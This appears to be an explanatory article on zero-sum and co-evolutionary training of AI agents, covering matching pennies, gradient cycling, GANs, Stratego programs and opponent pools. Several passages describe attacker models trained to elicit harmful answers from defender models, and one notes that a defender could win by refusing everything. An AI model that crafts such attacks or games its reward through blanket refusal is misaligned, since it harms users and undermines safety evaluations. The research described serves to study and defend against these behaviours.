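# Zero-sum and co-evolutionary training of AI agents: what changes when systems learn against each other

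## What is compared: opposed payoffs and mutual adaptation

Most machine-learning systems learn from a fixed task, such as labelling photographs or answering exam questions with known answers. Multi-agent training replaces some or all of that task with other programs. A chess program improves by playing other chess programs, and a language model learns to refuse harmful requests while another model learns to word them more cleverly. Engineers have built systems this way since the 1950s, and some of these systems have beaten the best human players at Go, chess and poker.

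Training an agent against an opponent involves two choices that are easy to confuse. The designer decides whether the rewards are zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, and whether the training is co-evolutionary, meaning that the opponent keeps learning too. A system can be both, only one, or neither.

### Policies, payoffs and equilibrium

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and training changes this rule. It may specify a single action for each situation or assign probabilities to several. A *payoff* is what the agent receives for the outcome. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the payoff is the total reward it can expect to collect.

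Matching pennies is about the smallest game that can illustrate the rest of the vocabulary. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's choice. The matcher wins a penny if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins one if they differ. In each cell below, the matcher's payoff comes first.

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
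| **Matcher: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell sum to zero, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-sum game as one whose payoffs sum to zero for every combination of strategies, and calls every other game *general-sum*. A game whose payoffs always sum to some other constant can be treated as zero-sum too. Chess tournaments award one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so the two players' scores in each game sum to one. Subtracting half a point from each score makes the total zero and gives neither player a reason to choose a different move.

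Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q. The coins agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the matcher's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A *best response* is the policy that earns most against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The matcher's best response is to always show heads if q is above one half and to always show tails if q is below one half. If q is exactly one half, every policy earns the matcher zero. The same reasoning applies to the mismatcher with the signs reversed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and the only one in this game is p = q = ½. The *value* of the game, which is the matcher's average payoff at equilibrium, is zero.

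A matcher who shows heads 70% of the time has left the equilibrium. The formula becomes 0.4 × (2q − 1), and a mismatcher who notices will set q to zero and show tails every time. The mismatcher then wins seven rounds in ten and loses three, so the matcher loses 0.4 of a penny per round. That figure is the policy's *exploitability*: how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game. (Some papers add up or average this quantity over all the players, so figures from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.)

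A mismatcher who plays half and half would not expose this weakness, because the 70% player breaks even against it on average, and a long record of even results would suggest a sound policy. A best response can also be highly exploitable itself. Showing tails every time is the best response to the 70% player, yet it has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible in this game. In large games such as Go, nobody can compute the best response exactly, so researchers train an opponent to exploit the policy and report how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

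The same two coins can illustrate the other kinds of game. If both players win a penny when the coins match and lose a penny when they differ, they are playing a *common-payoff game*, in which all players receive the same reward. Two heads and two tails are both equilibria, each worth a penny to both players. It is also an equilibrium for both players to toss at random, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but this earns them nothing on average. A pair of learners can therefore reach a Nash equilibrium in a common-payoff game and still do badly, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy guarantees its player the value of the game against any opponent. Games of mixed interests fall between these two kinds. For example, if the original payoffs are restored but both players are fined two pennies whenever both coins show tails, the players still compete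 over whether the coins match, but they share an interest in avoiding two tails.

### Checkers, sorting networks and cooperating parts

In 1955, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, finished his first checkers program that could learn. A version he described in 1959 contained two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised the weights in its scoring formula as it played, while Beta kept one formula for the whole game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's formula to Beta. When Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after a set number of these, usually three, the program set the leading term of Alpha's formula to zero to force a change in how it played. The payoffs are opposed, as in any game with a winner and a loser, but only Alpha learns, and Beta plays with a formula copied from an earlier Alpha.

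After 28 such games the program played well enough to be considered a better-than-average player, although Samuel found its learning erratic. One cause was that bad play by the opponent led the program to misjudge which features of a position were valuable.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved test inputs alongside the sorting networks they tested. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions of the form "compare items 3 and 9, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". Shorter lists are better. For 16 items, mathematicians had reduced the record from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis first evolved the networks alone. He placed 65,536 candidates on a grid and scored each by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly. In every generation he discarded the worse half, then recombined the survivors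 with their neighbours and mutated them. The best network had 65 comparisons. Populations settled early on a few decent designs and stayed with them, and after the first few generations most of the test inputs were too easy to distinguish one network from another.

He then made the test inputs evolve too, as a second population he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 inputs at one spot on the grid, and its score was the number of those inputs that the network at the same spot failed to sort. If the network's score is the number it sorted correctly, the two scores always add up to the size of the group. The payoffs are therefore opposed, and the process is co-evolution because both populations keep changing. Once many networks shared a flaw, parasites that hit the flaw multiplied, and the common design lost its advantage. The best network shrank to 61 comparisons, one more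 than the record.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. Hillis states that runs with parasites did consistently better and faster, but he reports only the best network from each method, with no spread over repeated runs. He also seeded the population with the 32 comparisons that begin most of the good known solutions. A larger problem is that the published comparison lacks a control in which the tests change without evolving. Hillis tried simply varying the tests over time and across the grid, but he did not describe either trial because evolving tests had given "the most interesting results". The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from tests adapting to the networks and how much came from the tests merely changing.

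In 1994, Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong applied co-evolution to populations that cooperate. To optimise a function of several variables, they gave each variable its own population. Each member supplies a value for only one variable, so the algorithm combines it with members of the other populations and scores the complete solution. A candidate scores well when it works well with its partners, which are also evolving.

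The field has since divided co-evolution into competitive and cooperative forms. A related distinction is based on what the individuals are. *Test-Based Coevolution* (2017), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, covers systems whose individuals are complete solutions or tests of those solutions, as with Hillis. *Compositional Coevolution* (2017), in the same encyclopedia, covers systems whose individuals are components that need others to make a whole, as with Potter and De Jong. According to both entries, test-based co-evolution overlaps heavily with competitive co-evolution, and compositional with cooperative, but the categories do not match exactly.

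### Two choices, six combinations

"Competitive" is a looser term than "zero-sum". A Monash University lecture, *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis*, describes competitive co-evolution as individuals gaining fitness at each other's expense, and gives Robert Axelrod's iterated prisoner's dilemma as the classic experiment. That game is general-sum. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners serve two years each if both stick to their lie and seven years each if both confess, so the total varies with their choices.

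Axelrod's work in the 1980s also shows that opponents can be made adaptive without changing the payoffs. He first evolved strategies against eight fixed entries from his computer tournaments. Later, using the same payoffs, he let the strategies in the evolving population play one another.

When payoffs are shared, the partner can also either learn or stay fixed. Potter and De Jong's partners all evolve, but Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked beside a fixed model of a human player, fitted to recordings of people. AdvGame, the method of *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), is a recent example of mixed payoffs where both agents learn. It trains an attacker, a language model that writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, together with a defender that should withstand them. Their objectives differ but are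 not perfectly opposed.

| | Opposed payoffs | Mixed payoffs | Shared payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The other side is frozen** | Samuel's checkers program (Alpha against Beta) | Axelrod's strategies against eight fixed tournament entries | Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked agent with a fixed human model |
| **The other side learns too** | Hillis's sorting networks and parasites | AdvGame | Potter and De Jong's cooperating populations |

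Real systems do not always stay in one cell. Samuel's Beta is frozen during a game but changes over a training run. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues, deliberately moves from the upper row to the lower. Training begins with a frozen defender and a learning attacker. The two then alternate, with one learning for a number of steps while the other is frozen. This is still co-evolution, because each side resumes learning against an opponent that has changed since its last turn.

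A method can also combine opposed and non-opposed payoffs. In the joint stage of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, the defender earns 1 minus the attacker's success score when it faces an attack, so these two payoffs are exactly opposed. But the attacker also collects auxiliary rewards, and the defender earns a separate reward on harmless requests. Without that reward, the defender could succeed by refusing everything. The complete game is therefore general-sum, with a zero-sum component.

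Papers still sometimes contrast "zero-sum" with "co-evolutionary", mostly because the systems they compare differ in several design choices at once. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* comes close to doing this. It contrasts its own design, in which two separate models each pursue their own reward "under evolving opponent behavior", with earlier zero-sum work such as Self-RedTeam, in which one model played both attacker and defender. The designs differ in both the payoffs and the number of models, so a reader can easily take "zero-sum" as the name for the older design and "co-evolving" as the name for the newer one. Yet the attacker and defender in Self-RedTeam also adapt to each other. Habit probably plays a part too, since "zero-sum" comes from game theory, which studies equilibria, and "co-evolution" comes from evolutionary computation, which studies how populations change.

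Other papers use the terms together. *COvolve* (2026) has both "Adversarial Co-Evolution" and "Two-Player Zero-Sum Game" in its title. Its method uses language models to write training environments and the policies that act in them, as program code. The two sides have opposed payoffs, and both keep changing. In each round, the method generates several variants of the latest environment and keeps the one on which the current mixture of policies scores lowest. It then generates several variants of a policy and keeps the one that does best in the new environment. Finally, it treats the table of results as a zero-sum game and computes the equilibrium mixture of policies.

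### What counts as co-evolution

The fullest recent definition has no payoffs in it at all. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey published in August, write the state of a whole system at step t as S(t) and the record of what its agents did as τ(t). An "evolution mechanism" Ω, which covers what gets updated, when and by what standard, produces the next state:

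S(t+1) = Ω(S(t), τ(t))

Co-evolution then requires two different units within the system that both change over time, with changes in each shaping how the other evolves. The survey applies this definition both to opponents, such as the hide-and-seek agents that learned to use tools against each other, and to collaborators, such as the two agents in CORY, where one answers a question, the other revises the answer, and they periodically swap roles. A unit can be an agent, the set of tasks, or the feedback rule.

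It is easy to check whether two units have changed, but harder to establish that they put pressure on each other. The formula marks mutual pressure with a double-headed arrow but gives no way to measure it, so someone has to judge whether the changes in y drove the changes in x. Someone also has to decide what counts as one unit. Zong and colleagues treat an agent as a model plus its "harness" (its prompts, memory and tools), so an agent whose model and harness both improve is still one evolving unit.

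The survey distinguishes co-evolution from two related methods. *Evolutionary optimisation* generates candidate programs or prompts, evaluates them and keeps the best. The candidates need not respond to one another, and Hillis's first runs, which used random test inputs and no parasites, were an example. *Self-play* trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, and it can work when only the current version learns. Samuel's program did not co-evolve by this definition, because Alpha improved against a Beta that did not learn on its own. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, did co-evolve, because its main agents trained alongside separate agents whose job was to find their weaknesses.

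The survey classifies Self-RedTeam as adversarial co-evolution even though it has only one model. Under the survey's definition, two agents can share a model and remain distinct if their harnesses give them different roles. One model with an attacker's prompt and a defender's prompt therefore counts as two agents, though a single training update changes both.

Much of the older literature defines co-evolution more broadly, so that it includes self-play. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a chapter in the Handbook of Natural Computing, describes co-evolutionary algorithms as ones that select on the outcomes of interactions among evolving entities, and a single population playing against itself fits that description. In 1998, Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair used "co-evolution" in the title of a paper on a clear case of self-play, in which they trained a backgammon player by pitting the current champion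 against a slightly mutated copy.

From here on, "co-evolution" means only training in which at least two separate learners keep changing and each change alters what the others must learn. Training a model against copies of itself is called self-play. The distinction matters because when one set of parameters plays both sides, whatever the model learns in one role is available in the other, so the sides cannot drift far apart in general ability. With separate learners, one may get so far ahead that the other loses every time and has nothing to learn from.

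## Why learners with opposed payoffs circle, and what makes them settle

Exact opposition between two players gives each of them a policy that is safe against anyone. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 with the *minimax theorem*. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when she uses policy x and her opponent uses policy y. In any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions,

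max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

In a zero-sum game, suppose the first player announces her policy and the opponent picks the reply that hurts her most. Now suppose the opponent announces first and she picks her best reply. If both play optimally and may randomise, her expected payoff is the same in either order. That payoff is the value of the game. Matching pennies shows why randomising matters. A matcher who must announce "heads" or "tails" first loses a penny, while one who hears the mismatcher's choice first wins a penny. If players can announce probabilities instead, choosing each side half the time gives an expected payoff of zero in either order.

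A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all pay the same, and players can mix them freely. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

Each inequality holds because either one player switches away from a best response or the other switches to one. The chain ends where it began, so all its payoffs are equal, and x paired with y′ is also an equilibrium. A designer therefore need not care which equilibrium training finds. If two programs learn equilibrium policies separately and then play each other, neither will do worse than the value of the game.

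Almost none of this holds in general-sum games. In the coin game where both players win by matching, if one player plays heads from one equilibrium and the other plays tails from another, both lose a penny. Equilibria can also have different payoffs, as they do in that game. Each player can still secure some minimum payoff, but an equilibrium policy may not secure it. The guarantee also requires exactly two sides, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when we add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the others' total.

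### Gradient steps around a solution

The theorem proves that a solution exists, but not that learners will reach it. Matching pennies shows the difficulty. The matcher's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads. With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, this becomes f(x, y) = xy, which the matcher wants to raise and the mismatcher wants to lower. The solution is x = y = 0.

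Let both players learn by gradient steps, each shifting its policy a little in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. With step size η, one simultaneous update is

x ← x + ηy  and  y ← y − ηx

After one step, the squared distance from the solution is (x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)². The cross terms cancel, leaving (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), whatever the starting point. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 over a hundred steps.

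The matcher starts at 70% heads (x = 0.4) and the mismatcher at half and half (y = 0). The mismatcher drifts toward tails to exploit the matcher. The matcher follows toward tails, the mismatcher swings back to heads, and the matcher follows again. A full lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further from the centre, where both play half and half. After about 185 steps the distance from the centre reaches 1, and within another quarter of a lap one player is showing the same side every time. Both players improve against the current opponent at every step, yet both become more exploitable. Smaller steps only slow this down, and at η = 0.01 each lap still adds about 3% to the distance.

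*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the spiral geometrically. If the players could adjust continuously, they would move around a circle centred on the equilibrium. A step of finite length follows the tangent to that circle, so it always lands outside it. An earlier proof by Bailey and Piliouras holds for a wide family of learning rules, even when the players use different rules or shrink their steps over time.

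A small change stops the spiral. Let the matcher move first and the mismatcher respond to the matcher's new policy:

x ← x + ηy, and then y ← y − ηx, using the new x

The quantity x² + y² + ηxy now stays constant from round to round, which can be checked by substituting the updates. For any η below 2, this confines the players to an ellipse, so they neither converge to the solution nor diverge from it. From a start at 0.4 with η = 0.1, their distance from the solution stays between 0.39 and 0.41. Bailey and colleagues prove the general version of this result and point out that alternation is common in training neural networks because it requires no copy of the old parameters.

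Practitioners often alternate in blocks of many steps, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do with their attacker and defender. In the xy game, k steps against a frozen opponent add up to one step of size kη, so the limit of 2 applies to kη. With η = 0.1, that limit is reached at 20 steps. Blocks of 19 steps keep the players on an ellipse about six times as long as it is wide, while with blocks of 21 steps, their distance from the equilibrium soon grows by almost 90% per round. Language models do not have payoffs as simple as xy, so the 20-step limit does not apply to them. But the example shows that training one side for longer before switching can make a stable alternation unstable.

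To make the players actually approach the solution, the update has to point inward. The *extragradient* method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, does this by looking ahead. Each player computes a trial step, evaluates its gradient at the point where the two trial steps would lead, and then applies that gradient from the original position. The trial point is (x + ηy, y − ηx), so the real update is

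x ← x + η(y − ηx) = (1 − η²)x + ηy
y ← y − η(x + ηy) = (1 − η²)y − ηx

The squared distance is multiplied by (1 − η²)² + η², which equals 1 − η² + η⁴. That is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1.

*Optimistic* methods get nearly the same effect without the extra computation. Each player steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one, as if the opponent will keep moving in the same direction.

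| Update rule in the xy game, η = 0.1 | Distance from the solution after 100 steps, starting at 0.4 | Gradients each player computes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.66 | 1 |
| Alternating | between 0.39 and 0.41 | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.24 | 2 |
| Optimistic | 0.24 | 1 |

This kind of look-ahead assumes that both players use it. Real rivals have no reason to arrange that, but it is easy in a laboratory, where one program usually trains both sides.

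### The average settles while the players keep moving

None of this seems necessary under an older line of theory, which measures a learner by its *regret*: how much more it would have earned per round, on average, with the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A "no-regret" learner's average regret shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of such learners called *follow the regularised leader*. At each moment, the learner plays the policy that maximises what it would have earned so far minus a penalty, which keeps it from putting everything on one action. In continuous time, the average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t. For matching pennies with the common entropy penalty, the constant is ln 2, or about 0.69 of a penny.

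Two no-regret learners in a zero-sum game reach an equilibrium on average, and the argument is short. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average policies, ū the first player's average payoff, and ε the most that either player regrets. The first player could not have done better than ū + ε with any fixed policy against ȳ. The second player, whose winnings are her losses, could not have held her below ū − ε with any fixed policy against x̄. So

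max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε

The left side is the exploitability of ȳ plus the exploitability of x̄, and neither can be negative, so the average policies become unexploitable as ε shrinks. The term ū cancels only because it is one player's gain and the other's loss. In general-sum games it does not cancel, and low regret guarantees only that the record of joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does.

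The theorem is about averages, though. A matcher who circles between 70% and 30% heads averages 50%, but an opponent can still exploit them for up to 0.4 of a penny along the way. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that the policies themselves are *Poincaré recurrent* whenever the game has an equilibrium that uses every action. From almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

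The proof rests on a nineteenth-century theorem by Henri Poincaré, which needs two conditions. The motion must stay within bounds, and it must preserve volume, so that a small cloud of starting points can change shape but never shrink. Such a cloud cannot converge on a point, and because it stays within bounds, it has to come back. The continuous xy game clearly meets both conditions, since the players travel around fixed circles. For the general case, the paper shows that a certain quantity stays constant during learning and that volume is preserved in the space of accumulated payoffs, from which each learner derives its policy. Changes in area also explain the update rules above. A simultaneous step multiplies areas by 1 + η², an alternating step leaves them unchanged, and an extragradient step multiplies them by 1 − η² + η⁴.

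Recurrence holds whichever penalty each player uses, even if the two differ. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep moving among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, with no randomising. This is rare in games with hidden information, where a player who never bluffs, or always does, is predictable. The theorem does not bound how long a return takes, and it applies only to continuous time. With ordinary discrete steps the players spiral outward, so the theorem describes the best behaviour that a naive learner can approach by taking ever smaller steps.

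Learners can keep circling even when the game changes along with them. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) shows this mathematically for a class of zero-sum games that themselves evolve. In the central example, a population plays a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each strategy's payoff also depends on a resource that dwindles as the strategy becomes popular and recovers as it becomes rare. The environment can be treated as an additional player with a fixed payoff table of its own, which makes the whole system an ordinary, larger game of opposed interests. The system is therefore still recurrent, as it is with fixed payoffs, and average behaviour still converges to the equilibrium of the time-averaged game.

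### Generative adversarial networks

Engineers first met the problem at scale in image generation. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives real images and generated ones, and outputs D, its estimated probability that an image is real. In the original formulation, the discriminator tries to maximise

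average of log D on real images + average of log(1 − D) on generated images

and the generator tries to minimise the same quantity. The game is zero-sum, and both networks learn, so it is also co-evolution. At the solution the generated images are distributed exactly like the real ones, the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time, and the quantity equals −log 4.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the solution, then trained the generator with a different loss. Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so the zero-sum loss gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the discriminator computes a score s and converts it to a probability D with the logistic function. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so when D is 0.01 the generator receives a signal of size 0.01. If the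 generator instead maximises log D, the slope is 1 − D, or 0.99. Both losses push s upward, but at this value of D the second gives a signal 99 times as large.

When the generator maximizes log D instead of minimizing log(1 − D), the game is no longer zero-sum. On a generated image, the discriminator's payoff is log(1 − D) and the generator's is log D. These add up to about −1.4 when D is one half and −4.6 when D is 0.01, so the minimax theorem does not apply to this game. Goodfellow and colleagues made this change because the discriminator was too far ahead. It does not reduce the circling, because near the solution D is close to one half, where the generator's old and new losses have the same slope.

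The smallest possible GAN is the xy game. In an example that Lars Mescheder and colleagues analysed in 2018, every real data point is 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator scores a number by multiplying it by ψ. If the discriminator is rewarded for the gap between its real and fake scores, it is trained to lower ψθ while the generator is trained to raise it. Larger GANs show similar behaviour. Luke Metz and colleagues (2016) trained one on points scattered around eight spots arranged in a ring. The generator put all its output on one spot until the discriminator learned to reject it, then moved to another, and never covered all eight. They largely fixed this by making each generator update account for the discriminator's next several updates, an approach related to the extragradient idea.

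### Pulling each policy toward a reference

The regret theorem suggests averaging as a remedy, but this is awkward with neural networks. The theorem concerns the average of all past policies, and averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their behaviour. Some methods keep the past policies and train against them, as fictitious play does. A substitute that needs fewer resources is to keep a running average of the parameters and use it only when the agent is deployed.

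Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested this substitute in an online strategy game where two players expand across a grid, mostly hidden from each other, and try to capture the other's base. They averaged the parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. At first the averaged policy was weaker than the latest one because it still included parameters from early in training. From iteration 4,000 onward it beat the latest policy at every checkpoint of all three large runs, by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to scoring about 59%. By iteration 39,000 the lead had shrunk to 32 points. They suggest that the average retains behaviour against opponents that the latest policy no longer meets, but leave open whether that is the reason. The no-regret guarantee does not cover averaged parameters, so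 the support for this method is experimental.

Regularisation changes the game so that the latest policy itself can settle. Each player pays a penalty for straying from a *reference policy*. In the xy game, let the reference be the point (a, b) and the strength of the pull α:

x ← x + η(y − α(x − a))  and  y ← y − η(x + α(y − b))

The players now approach a resting point if the step size η is smaller than 2α/(1 + α²), which is about 2α when the pull is weak. With larger steps they spiral outward as before. A designer who weakens the pull must therefore also shorten the steps.

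The resting point is slightly off the solution. Its distance from the solution is the reference's distance multiplied by α/√(1 + α²), or about a tenth when α is 0.1. With that α, if the matcher shows heads 70% of the time in the reference and the mismatcher 50%, the players come to rest at 50.2% and 48.0%. Making the resting point the new reference and starting again reduces the distance from 0.4 to 0.04 and then to 0.004. Keeping the original reference and gradually weakening the pull also removes the remaining error.

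*Regularised Nash dynamics* changes the reference policy during training. Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind used it in 2022 for DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. The method subtracts a penalty from a player's reward for choosing actions more often than the reference policy does, and adds the same amount to the opponent's reward, so the modified game is still zero-sum. Once the players have settled in the modified game, their policies become the next reference.

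*Magnetic mirror descent*, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes both forces explicitly. Each update balances a high payoff against two penalties. One penalty limits the step by keeping the new policy close to the current one, and the other pulls it toward a reference policy called the magnet. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The designer can move the magnet or weaken its pull over time.

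### Stratego, from DeepNash to Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The search methods that succeeded in poker depend on tracking what each player might hold, which is feasible with the 1,326 possible hands of Texas hold'em but not in Stratego. Good play requires frequent bluffing, so a policy that keeps changing to exploit its own latest weakness is inadequate. DeepNash learned the game by self-play, which can lead to this kind of cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a single policy that favors rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again.

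DeepNash used no search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 counted games on the Gravon website and reached the site's top three, a large advance at the time over programs that barely matched amateurs. Later evidence makes the result look less impressive. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that opponents did not know they were playing a program whose fixed strategy they could probe from game to game. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

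Sokota and colleagues built a successor called Ataraxos. In July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for a weakness and money at stake in each game. This makes the match a rough test of exploitability as well as strength, though one human playing 20 games is far from a best response. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

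| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play games** | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| **Training cost at 2025 prices** | $3 million to $4.5 million (estimate) | under $8,000 |
| **Search during play** | none | about 1.3 seconds per move |
| **Record against top players** | 19 wins, 9 losses in mixed demonstration games | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws against Niemeijer |

The cost estimate for DeepNash relies on one author's recollection that training took two to three months, and part of the saving comes from a very fast simulator. But the number of games, which does not depend on hardware, fell more than thirtyfold. DeepMind told Sokota's team that the DeepNash code no longer runs, so the two programs cannot play each other.

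Ataraxos keeps its reference policy fixed and weakens the pull toward it over time. For the network that chooses moves, the reference picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Early in training the pull is strong and the updates are large, and both shrink on a schedule. This follows the matching condition from the xy game, and Sokota and colleagues give the same reason for it, that keeping the steps in proportion to the pull damps the cycles. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the policy improved fast at first, then stopped randomising, had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, the policy stayed undeveloped. Removing the schedule for either the pull or the learning rate materially changed performance across three repeated runs, although the team did not retune the other settings.

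The pull toward the trained policy matters even for a single move. During play, Ataraxos samples possible identities for the hidden pieces, plays candidate moves forward, and updates its policy for that one decision. This search raised its rating from 2095 to 2218 in the team's tests. Without the penalty for leaving the trained policy, the same search lowered the rating to 1733. According to Sokota and colleagues, the search had overfitted to quirks in the network's own play that other opponents did not share.

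The program is also strong without search. In Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The closest was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws.

Researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy gradients in games with hidden information, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Max Rudolph and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Ataraxos, tested this assumption on standard benchmark games. They found that ordinary policy gradients with a simple regulariser, when carefully tuned, match or outperform the specialised methods.

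The Generals.io agent provides further evidence from a different group. Straka and colleagues trained it only against its current self and rewarded it only for winning and for *entropy*, a measure of how much a policy randomises. The entropy bonus weakly pulls the policy toward uniform play. Their learning rule also limits how far one update can move the policy, so they left out the additional penalty that would have made it magnetic mirror descent. Training stayed stable. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the game's two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

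The two teams differ on how precisely the balance must be tuned. Sokota and colleagues found that scheduling the learning rate was crucial for fast early progress and avoiding a later plateau. Straka and colleagues trained comparably strong agents with three differently shaped schedules, and suspect that the range of values matters more than the shape. However, they ran each schedule only once, and all three still reduced the entropy bonus and the step size as training went on.

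## Training against a pool of opponents

Designers can also steady a learner by changing its opponents, an older approach than regularisation, which changes the learner's reward or update. They save copies of the agents during training and draw opponents from this *opponent pool*, so a new policy has to cope with old opponents as well as the latest one.

### Rock-paper-scissors, with and without a memory

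Let a win at rock-paper-scissors be worth one point, a loss minus one and a draw nothing. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s,

rock earns s − p,  paper earns r − s,  scissors earns p − r

The value of the game is zero, so the largest of these three numbers is the opponent's exploitability.

In naive self-play, each new agent trains only against the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces an agent that always plays rock, then one that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new agent wins 100% of its games against its predecessor, yet every agent has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

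*Fictitious play*, which George Brown published in 1951, keeps all the past policies and computes each new one as the best response to their average. To play this average, a player picks one stored policy at random before each game and uses it until the game ends. Starting again from rock:

| Policies in the pool | Mixture (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
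| R | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1 |
| R, P | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | paper | 1/2 |
| R, P, P | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | paper or scissors; take scissors | 1/3 |
| R, P, P, S | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | scissors | 1/4 |
| R, P, P, S, S | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | scissors | 1/5 |
| R, P, P, S, S, S | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | scissors or rock; take rock | 1/6 |

In the second row, paper is the best response again because it beats rock and draws with itself, while scissors would win half its games and lose half. The new policies still cycle through the three actions, now in runs of three. Each policy is still fully exploitable alone, but the mixture improves. If the learner switches action whenever two are tied, as in the table, a pool of t policies has an exploitability of exactly 1/t. If it repeats its last action instead, exploitability falls more slowly, and a pool of 100 has an exploitability of 0.08 instead of 0.01.

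*Double oracle*, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, replaces the plain average with an equilibrium. It treats the stored policies as the actions of a smaller game, the metagame, and records how each policy does against each of the others. It then finds a Nash equilibrium of the metagame, computes a best response to the equilibrium mixture and adds that response to the pool. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend this to games too large for exact calculation by using reinforcement learning to approximate the best response and simulated games to estimate the payoffs.

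| Policies in the pool | Equilibrium of the metagame | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | all rock | paper | 1 |
| R, P | all paper | scissors | 1 |
| R, P, S | one third each | nothing does better than draw | 0 |

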